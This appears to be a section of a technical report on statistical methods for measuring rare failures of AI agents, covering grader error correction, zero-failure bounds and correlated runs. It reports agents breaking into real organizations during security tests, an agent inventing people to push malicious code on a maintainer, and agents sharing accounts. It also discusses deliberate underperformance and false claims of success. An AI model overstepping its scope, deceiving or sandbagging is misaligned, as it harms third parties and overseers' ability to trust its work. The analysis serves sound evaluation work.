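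### From the families to ordinary use

The failure rate on tasks chosen because they cause trouble is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues likewise object that automated red-teaming can show where and how a model fails but not how likely those failures are. Still, results on these tasks can bound part of the ordinary failure rate if the company knows how often each mechanism occurs in ordinary work.

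Assign each ordinary task to at most one mechanism. Let $w_k$ be the share of ordinary tasks with mechanism $k$, and $r_k$ the failure rate in those tasks. The remaining tasks, with none of the $K$ listed mechanisms, make up a share $w_0$ and have a failure rate $r_0$. The failure rate in ordinary use is then

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k r_k+w_0 r_0.$$

The evaluators don't know $r_k$, but they have measured $s_k$, the failure rate in the family built around that mechanism. If they made the family's tasks at least as tempting as ordinary tasks with the same mechanism, then $r_k\le s_k$, and the sum over the listed mechanisms can be no larger than $\sum_k w_k s_k$. With invented figures for the four families, and ignoring the uncertainty in each of them, the calculation looks like this:

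| Family | Share of ordinary tasks | Failure rate in the family | Failures per 1,000 ordinary tasks, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous permission | 5% | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Blocked task | 2% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Deadline | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Misleading tool output | 0.5% | 4% | 0.2 |
| Together | 17.5% | | 0.7 |

Misleading tool output has by far the highest failure rate, but it contributes no more failures than the blocked tasks because it comes up much less often. Three of the four families exceed 1 in 1,000 on their own, so this assistant would fail the stricter standard, though it might still meet the limit in ordinary use.

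The bound depends on the tests being harder than real tasks. Real tasks can be longer and messier than the tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than at work. The families also provide no information about $r_0$, the failure rate on the other 82.5% of the company's work. To stay within its limit, the company in this example can have only 0.3 further failures per 1,000 tasks, so $r_0$ would have to be below about 0.36 in 1,000. The company needs a separate sample of ordinary tasks to check this and to estimate the shares in the table.

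## Grading rare failures without being misled by grader errors

Every rate so far has been calculated as if the grader were always right. When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can flag many more passing responses than real failures.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of successful runs that it leaves unflagged; the successful runs it does flag are false alarms. The base rate is the true share of failures among all runs. Suppose the company's assistant performs 10,000 tasks and steps out of scope in ten of them, which is exactly the tolerated rate. A language model with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity grades the runs. On average, this happens:

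| | Real failures | Successful runs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,940 | 9,941 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 59 flags, or 15%, are real failures. Evaluators who counted every flag as a failure would report 5.9 failures per 1,000 tasks, almost six times the true rate. Higher sensitivity would hardly help, since a grader that caught all ten failures would still be right about only 17% of its flags. Raising specificity to 99.95% would cut false alarms to five, and 64% of the flags would then be real failures.

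This problem is hard to see in a test set with many failures. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, people checked a language-model grader on 500 responses. The grader caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so 81% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates and one failure in 1,000 runs, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added something harmless about the topic, such as why the request was dangerous. Better instructions might prevent many of these mistakes, so it helps to read false alarms as well as count them.

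Production systems have the same problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated graders at the education company MagicSchool and how false alarms can outnumber real failures even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list to flag mistreatment, and a human audit of one category found that 16.4% of its flags were correct. Larger searches need a far lower false-alarm rate. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the search found four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. A grader with one false alarm per million transcripts would have flagged about 480 harmless ones in that search.

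### Subtracting the false alarms

If the evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can work back from flags to failures. Let $s$ be the sensitivity, $a$ the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity) and $q$ the share of runs that the grader flags. Flags come from the failures it catches and the successes it flags by mistake:

$$q=sR+a(1-R).$$

Solving for $R$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and has long served to correct the results of medical screening tests:

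$$\hat R=\frac{\hat q-\hat a}{\hat s-\hat a}.$$

In the example, $(0.0059-0.005)/(0.9-0.005)$ is about 0.001, the true rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the grader raises 45 flags instead of 59, the estimate is minus 0.56 failures per 1,000 tasks. About one test in nine would give a negative estimate even if the evaluators knew both error rates exactly. Rounding such a result up to zero makes the assistant look perfect, when the grader only raised fewer false alarms than usual.

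In practice the evaluators have to estimate the error rates too. Suppose people check 1,000 successful runs and find that the grader flagged five. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is then 0.16% to 1.16%. Across that interval, 59 flags in the main test give corrected rates from 4.8 failures per 1,000 down to minus 6.4. To estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.1 per 1,000, people would have to check about 500,000 successful runs. It would take far less work for them to grade all 10,000 runs in the test.

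Missed failures cause a different problem. Suppose people check every flag and find no real failure in $n$ runs. With a perfect grader, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about $3/n$. A grader with sensitivity $s$ reveals failures at a rate of only $sR$, so the bound applies to $sR$, and the bound on $R$ itself is looser by a factor of $1/s$:

$$R\lesssim\frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{3}{n}.$$

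After 3,000 runs without a confirmed failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for a perfect grader, 1.1 in 1,000 at 90% sensitivity and 2 in 1,000 at 50%. Sensitivity is hard to measure because the grader has to be tested on real failures. If it catches 18 of 20 known failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the bound to 1.4 in 1,000.

### Corrections that combine human and automated grades

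Researchers call the use of one language model to grade another "LLM-as-a-judge". Several recent papers combine a large set of outputs graded only by the judge with a small calibration set graded by both the judge and people.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the Rogan-Gladen correction in simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The simulated judge recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Across 10,000 repetitions, for all but a few values of the true accuracy, 95% intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never contained it. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

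An unbiased estimate that combines a model judge's grades with human grades can still be less precise than one from the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two estimates for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For the same number of human grades, none of the judges reduced the variance. GPT-4.1-mini did reduce it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark to judge.

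Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. It starts with the share of runs that the judge flags in the large set and subtracts the judge's average error in the calibration set of $m$ runs:

$$\hat R_{\text{PPI}}=\hat q-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j-y_j).$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the judge's grade and $y_j$ is the human grade, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human failure rate and uses the judge's grades only to the extent that they reduce the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

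Prediction-powered inference requires the human-graded runs to resemble the test runs. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of failures differs between the two sets, while Rogan-Gladen does not. This is a serious objection to using it for rare failures, because evaluators will usually add known failures to the human-graded set to have any at all.

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but they can change from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the correction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used one set of error rates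 for both models in biology, a corrected comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The company should not assume that a calibration from its old assistant holds for the new one, especially if training has made the remaining failures subtler.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human grades, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error over repeated samples fell by up to about 9%. The paper's analysis also shows that, at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the result 999 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity.

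The company's question is whether the failure rate is below a limit, and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for exactly that. It estimates the judge's error rates from human grades and makes the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in them. They also work out when this test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test on the human grades alone. With $\alpha$ as the tolerated rate, the condition for large samples is

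$$(s-a)^2>\frac{\alpha^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{R}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{1-R}}{R(1-R)}.$$

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.5 in 1,000, half the limit. The left side is then 0.80 and the right side is about 10, so the company should ignore the judge. The judge would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.02%. Feng and colleagues' main demonstration uses a limit of 25%, and they warn that their approximations may lose precision for rare failures.

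### Reviewing in two stages

All of these methods use human grades to estimate how often the automated grader errs. When failures are rare, evaluators can use the same effort better by having people read every flagged run. This removes the false alarms, so nobody has to estimate how many there are.

The reviewers first need a written definition of a failure, with borderline cases. For the company's assistant, these might include an attempt that the server blocked, a file that the assistant opened but did not change, and a server that it wrongly believed to be in scope. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes real examples of the last case. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during security exercises, and in two of the runs, the model had wrongly concluded that the real organization was part of the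 exercise. The instructions stated that there was no internet access but did not limit where the model could look. The company would be wise to count such a run as a failure whatever the assistant believed, since the harm to the server's owner is the same.

Evaluators can't measure a grader's errors without a clear definition of failure. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that were supposed to stick to a source text, after planting a false claim that a model might repeat. The judges flagged some answers that avoided the planted claim. Human reviewers examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found none that was clearly false. Of the 25 answers, 22 contained some other real error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear.

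The first-stage grader should be cheap and very sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes panels of judges that stop as soon as one judge passes an output. This saves money in production, but it is the wrong rule for counting rare failures because it catches a failure only if every judge flags it. If three judges each have 90% sensitivity and make independent mistakes, all three will flag only 73% of failures, while at least one will flag 99.9%. If each judge also has 99.5% specificity, counting any single flag produces about 150 false alarms in 10,000 runs, which people can read in a few days. Judges tend to miss the same failures, so the real gain would be smaller.

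If the first grader refuses to grade a run, that run should also go to a person. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, the judge model Fanar refused disproportionately often to grade responses that violated those rights. When its prompt included no examples, it missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm among the responses it did grade.

People then review all the flagged runs and a random sample of the unflagged ones, shuffled together so that they can't tell which is which. Suppose there are $N$ runs, of which the grader leaves $U$ unflagged. If people confirm $K$ of the flags and find $j$ failures among $m$ sampled unflagged runs, the estimate is

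$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\Big(K+U\,\frac{j}{m}\Big).$$

The variance formulas of Chen, Lu and colleagues allow a comparison with the other methods. In each row below, people grade 1,000 runs. In the first four rows, those runs are a random sample in addition to the 10,000 that the automated grader grades. The automated grader again has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

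| Method | Approximate standard error, failures per 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Human grades alone | 1.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 |
| PPI++ | 0.94 |
| All 59 flagged runs and 941 unflagged ones | 0.44 |

Two of the corrections do worse than discarding the automated grades, and PPI++ gains only 6%. The two-stage review more than halves the error.

Its weak point is the sample of unflagged runs. In the example, a sample of 941 has only a 9% chance of including the one missed failure. If it does, that failure stands for about 10.6 in the whole test, and the estimate jumps from 0.9 to 2.0 per 1,000. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure, the sample has to be about three divided by the rate of missed failures:

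| Missed failures among unflagged runs | Unflagged runs to review |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The last row is close to the company's case, and it requires three times as many runs as the whole test contains. Even if a sample of 3,000 contains no missed failures, the grader could still be missing one per 1,000 runs, which equals the company's entire limit. A sample of practical size can expose a grader that misses most failures, but it can't confirm that sensitivity is 90% rather than 70%.

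The evaluators can learn more about the grader's sensitivity by planting known failures among the runs. They could take these from old incidents and from the misbehaving model they used to check the task families. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* recommends a pool of severe cases that a grader must always mark as failures. Planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the random sample is still necessary. People can also read a larger share of the unflagged runs that the grader rated as suspicious, as long as the estimate weights the suspicious runs and the rest by the size of each group. When Shen and colleagues grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, their squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best rival method.

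The sample also has to be random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* describes an audit that covered the first part of a list. Five of the list's seven real cases were in its first 22 rows, so the audited part had a higher proportion of real cases than the rest.

### Where to put the severity cut

When a grader gives severity scores, the failure rate depends on where the evaluators set the cutoff. Angell and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.75 for StrongREJECT scores, so an answer that scored 0.5 counted the same as a complete refusal.

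Invented results for the company's 10,000 runs show what is at stake:

| Lowest severity that counts as a failure | Runs | Failures per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a file outside the scope | 24 | 2.4 |
| Changing something outside the scope | 9 | 0.9 |
| Destroying data outside the scope | 2 | 0.2 |

The measured rate is above the limit of 1 in 1,000 with the first cut and below it with the other two. Which cut to use depends on which actions the company is prepared to tolerate at that rate, so it can't be determined statistically. If unauthorized reading would expose patient records, the first cut is the right one. The company should choose the cut before it sees any results and publish the rates for all three, so that a customer with different priorities can use another.

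Graders disagree most about borderline cases, so the measured failure rate is unstable when many responses fall near the pass/fail threshold. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses to attacks as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After they settled their disagreements, only 132 responses were clearly safe or clearly harmful. Of those 132, GPT-4o matched the human label on only 103 and Llama-Guard on 102. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automated judges disagreed, so ordinary responses should be easier to grade. A judge's instructions can also shift the threshold unintentionally. In *UDHRBench*, adding examples to the prompt changed the threshold at which judges reported a violation, but did not reliably improve their agreement with people.

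The company would do better to define the levels by what happened to the server than by how bad the transcript sounds. A grader can check a log to see whether the assistant deleted a file, but deciding whether a transcript is "moderately harmful" takes much more judgment.

### Failures that leave no trace

A grader can only judge what is in the record it is given. The graders that Williams and colleagues used labelled only the assistant's final turn, which was the only turn the new model had written. An assistant that works through 50 steps could copy a forbidden file at step 12 and end with a summary that shows no sign of it. A grader that labelled only the final turn would then miss the failure.

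*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows that they haven't. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the researchers tried five judge models with five kinds of prompt. They measured the probability that a judge ranks a random false claim of success as more suspicious than a random run without one, where guessing gives 0.5. No combination exceeded 0.65. Simple classifiers that weight words by their rarity reached 0.83 and, for the same amount of human review, found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. For higher-stakes uses, the paper recommends checking the agent's actions directly against the environment.

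The company can compare its server logs with the scope of the task. This check works however convincing the assistant's report is, but someone has to think to log the right things. Anthropic and its testing partner did not know that the machines in the security exercises had live internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* dates the earliest break-in to April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed the incidents at the end of July. By then it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorized access in six, or about 1 in 23,500.

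Human review of unflagged runs can't reveal invisible failures either, because the reviewers read the same record as the grader. Suppose a quarter of the assistant's failures leave no trace in that record and the grader catches 90% of the rest. Its real sensitivity is then 67.5%, so a zero-failure bound should be looser by a factor of about 1.5 than with a perfect grader. The evaluators would still measure a sensitivity of 90%, because they know only about failures that left a trace.

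Deception is the hardest failure to grade. If the assistant says that it verified all the backups, a log can show that it opened only half of them. But if it deliberately does mediocre work and claims to have done its best, the transcript may look the same as an honest attempt. The evaluators can run each task in two versions, one of which gives the assistant a reason to do badly, and compare the average quality over many runs. A consistent gap would be evidence of deliberate underperformance even if no single run looked wrong. But it wouldn't show which runs were deceptive, and a gap caused by one run in 1,000 would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. Grading transcripts therefore can't support a claim that this kind of failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, however many transcripts the company collects.

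## How many runs a claim about a rare rate needs

Even if the grader makes no mistakes and the company's assistant completes its test without a failure, the true failure rate may be above zero. An assistant that steps out of scope on average once in 5,000 tasks has an 82% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. The company needs to know how high the rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of a clean test.

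### The bound after a clean test

If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

A test of $n$ runs with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below $p$, at 95% confidence, if more than 95% of such tests would turn up a failure at any higher rate. The number of runs needed is $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$, rounded up. A claim of "below 1 in 1,000" therefore takes 2,995 clean runs, and "below 1 in 10,000" takes 29,956. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs. Going from 95% to 99% at 1 in 1,000 increases the number only to 4,603.

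For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so the bound is close to $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reading reports of zero complications in more than 30 patients.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Showing that the new agent is no worse would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

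The 95% is the chance that an assistant that fails in exactly 1 of 1,000 tasks will fail at least once in 2,995 runs. The other 5% of the time, it will pass the test with no failures. A clean record doesn't mean that an assistant has a 95% chance of being below the limit, since that also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. Even an assistant with half the tolerated rate has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs, which is why a pass rule may allow a few failures in a larger test.

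If an assistant fails and the engineers repair it, they have to start counting clean runs again from zero, because the earlier runs tested the assistant as it was before the repair. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program.

### When some runs fail

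Most introductory textbooks calculate the interval as the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, assuming that the estimate follows a normal distribution. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. The formula is little better with one failure in 3,000 runs. It gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.88 in 1,000, and the company would conclude that its assistant meets the limit.

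An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has about a 20% chance of producing at most one failure in 3,000 runs. In all those cases the upper bound from the normal approximation is below the true rate, so the bound is too low in about 20% of tests instead of the intended 5%.

Clopper-Pearson intervals avoid this by using the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible count. After $x$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which so few failures would have had only a small probability $\alpha$, and the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which so many would have had that probability:

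$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha,\qquad \sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

For a single upper bound, $\alpha$ is 5%, and with $x=0$ the first equation becomes the zero-failure bound. For a two-sided 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 2.5% on each side. One failure in 3,000 runs gives an upper bound of 1.6 in 1,000, so the company can't make its claim. Because of the guarantee, the intervals are often somewhat wider than necessary.

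The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has counted out-of-scope actions in real runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

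AISI attributes the actions in one of the ten runs to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5, which allows a breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
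| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The normal formula would have given 3.3% to 13.1% for the last row, so the two methods give similar intervals once there are ten failures. But the last row is an average over whatever mix of models AISI happened to run. The absence of failures in the five other models is also weak evidence that they rarely fail, because even if they all had the same failure rate, it could be as high as 8%.

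All four intervals assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours that came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The nine Mythos 5 runs therefore provide less information than nine separate decisions to break the rules would, and the true interval is wider than the one in the table. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and a confidence interval does not measure that.

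### An estimate costs more than a bound

It takes many more runs to measure a rare rate precisely than to show that it lies below a limit. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the rate itself, is

$$\frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat R)}{R}=\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{nR}}.$$

To estimate a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%, a test needs enough runs to produce about 100 failures. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, that means about a million runs, whereas supporting an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, Kim and colleagues give a figure of ten million runs.

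This level of precision matters for comparing models that both look nearly perfect. On one of their math templates, with a majority vote over 16 answers, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The second model fails 2.4 times as often, though both are right more than 99.9% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a direct test would need around 53,000 votes per model, or about 840,000 answers from each. The researchers used an estimator that needs fewer answers because it samples failures more often than they occur. But they still left out combinations of template and model with too few failures to estimate, so their published rates provide little information about the most reliable cases.

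### Runs that resemble one another

Suppose the company runs 100 tasks in each of its 30 families. If all 3,000 runs are clean and independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. But the runs are probably not independent, because an assistant that mishandles one task in a family is likely to mishandle others.

Let $r_k$ be the failure rate in family $k$, and suppose the evaluators drew the families at random from a large collection with an average rate of $R$. The correlation between two runs in the same family is the part of the total variance that comes from differences between families:

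$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_k)}{R(1-R)}.$$

Each run has $m-1$ others in its family, and each of those adds a covariance of $\rho R(1-R)$. For $K$ families with $m$ runs each, the variance of the measured rate is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{R(1-R)}{Km}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 100 runs per family and a correlation of 0.05, it is $1+99\times0.05=5.95$. The 3,000 runs then count as about 504 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, six times the company's limit.

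When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.05 between runs in the same family can mean that the failures are highly concentrated. For example, if one family in 51 fails in 5.1% of its runs and the others never fail, the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the correlation is 0.05. If evaluators pick 30 families at random from this population, there is a 55% chance that their 3,000 runs will contain no failures. If the runs were independent, that chance would be 5%.

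Evaluators usually estimate the correlation by comparing how much results vary between and within families. After a clean test neither kind of variation exists, so they have to assume a value:

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound after 3,000 clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 504 | 0.6% |
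| 0.2 | 20.8 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 9.5% |

The bound varies by a factor of 95 depending on a number that the test can't measure. An older version of the assistant that did fail probably gives the best estimate of that number, although repairs may have changed which families cause failures. The equivalent number of runs is also an approximation, because two collections of families can have the same correlation but different chances of a test with no failures.

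The last row of the table can also be read more simply, as a bound on the share of families that fail. If a family counts as failing when it produces at least one failure in its 100 runs, the test has 30 results, all of them clean. The zero-failure bound for 30 trials is 9.5%, so as many as 9.5% of families of this kind could still fail. This bound requires no assumption about correlation. With the ten held-out families alone, the bound is 26%.

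The 0.6% and the 9.5% describe a wider collection of families, and they hold only if the 30 are a random sample from it. The company's evaluators thought of their families one by one and probably began with the obvious ones. They could come closer to a random sample by listing every permission the assistant lacks and drawing at random from the list, though this would still miss mechanisms unrelated to permissions.

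If the company limits its claim to the 30 families it tested, it can treat them as fixed and avoid the problem altogether. Differences between families then do no harm, provided the evaluators drew the tasks in each family independently. The same 3,000 clean runs therefore support several different claims:

| Claim | 95% upper bound | What it assumes about the families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure rate over these 30 families | 0.1% | Nothing |
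| Failure rate in one particular family | 3.0% | Nothing |
| Average failure rate over all such families | About 0.6% | A random sample, with a correlation of 0.05 |
| Share of such families that would fail at least once in 100 runs | 9.5% | A random sample |

If a company tests 30 families and announces "below 1 in 1,000", its tests support the claim in the first row, but its customers will probably take the announcement to mean something closer to the claim in the third.

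### Many inputs or many samples

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a single task. If the evaluators use $N$ tasks and sample the assistant $k$ times on each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)]}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{Nk}.$$

Running each task more times reduces only the error from variation within tasks, not between them. For a fixed number of runs, the best way to estimate the average is therefore to run as many different tasks as possible, once each. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.05, 3,000 runs spread over 30 tasks give the same precision as 504 independent runs. Spread over 300 tasks, they are equivalent to 2,069 independent runs, and over 3,000 tasks, to the full 3,000.

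Extra runs in the same families soon stop helping. However many runs the company adds to its 30 families, the total can't count as more than $30/0.05=600$ independent runs, so the bound can't fall below 0.5%. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 about the wider collection, it would need 179 families at 100 runs each (17,900 runs) or 435 families at ten runs each (4,350 runs).

Writing and checking a new scenario may cost far more than another run, which is a good reason to reuse scenarios. If a new scenario costs $c$ times as much as a run, the most economical number of runs per scenario is about

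$$k=\sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

With a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives about 19 runs per scenario if a scenario costs as much as 20 runs, and about 44 if it costs as much as 100. The formula is for estimating an average, and judging a single task still takes many runs of that task. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to a harmful request and found none harmful, they could put the probability of that request eliciting a harmful answer below about 3 in 10,000. But they had only 313 requests from which to generalise to others.

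### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluators believe about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. This produces the kind of statement people usually want, such as "there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000".

The convenient choice for a failure rate is a beta distribution, with two parameters $a$ and $b$ and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. After $n$ clean runs, a $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ prior becomes $\text{Beta}(a,b+n)$. When $a=1$, the new 95% bound is

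$$1-0.05^{1/(n+b)},$$

which is exactly the zero-failure bound for $n+b$ runs. The prior counts as $b$ clean runs that nobody carried out. Suppose the company has 1,000 clean runs and chooses $b=1{,}995$. It can now claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, but two thirds of the support comes from the prior, which had already put the bound at 1.5 in 1,000 before anyone tested anything.

An apparently neutral prior doesn't solve this. Statisticians often use $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, or $\text{Beta}(0.5,0.5)$, which puts more weight near zero and one. After 3,000 clean runs, the first gives a bound of 1.0 in 1,000 and the second gives 0.64 in 1,000. The company could make its claim after about 1,920 runs with the second prior, over a thousand fewer than with the first. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors aren't really uninformative when there are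 no failures. Both priors also start with a 50% chance that the failure rate is above 50%, which is absurd for most systems anyone would consider releasing.

They recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they set the mean at the old agent's risk of 0.15% and allowed a 5% chance that the new one was more than five times as dangerous. After the 167 patients, the 95% bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound that the rule of three gives for the same patients. Nearly all of that improvement therefore came from the assumption that the new agent would resemble the old one. This assumption may be quite reasonable for two chemicals with the same purpose, but it is harder to justify for a new AI model, whose behaviour can differ from its predecessor's in unintended ways.

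Littlewood and Strigini show how little a clean test contributes by itself. Someone who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of lasting another $t_0$ hours. Likewise, with a uniform prior, the company's assistant has about an even chance of completing the next 3,000 tasks without a failure after 3,000 clean ones, and about a 9% chance of getting through a month with 30,000 tasks.

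Winkler and colleagues have a good argument against relying on upper bounds alone. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average of their Bayesian distribution, so the supposedly cautious bound made the disease look less likely. Similarly, if evaluators put an upper bound on the grader's false-alarm rate into the Rogan-Gladen correction, they subtract too many false alarms and make the assistant look safer. Adding up several bounds has the opposite effect and overstates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three figures gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5% implies.

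For a release decision, the company could report both the classical and Bayesian bounds and publish the prior, which it should choose before the test. A customer who finds the prior too generous can then use a different one.

### Where direct testing runs out

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with aircraft software. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But without strong prior beliefs, establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing without a failure. In another of their examples, someone who wants a median of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million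 hours from the start.

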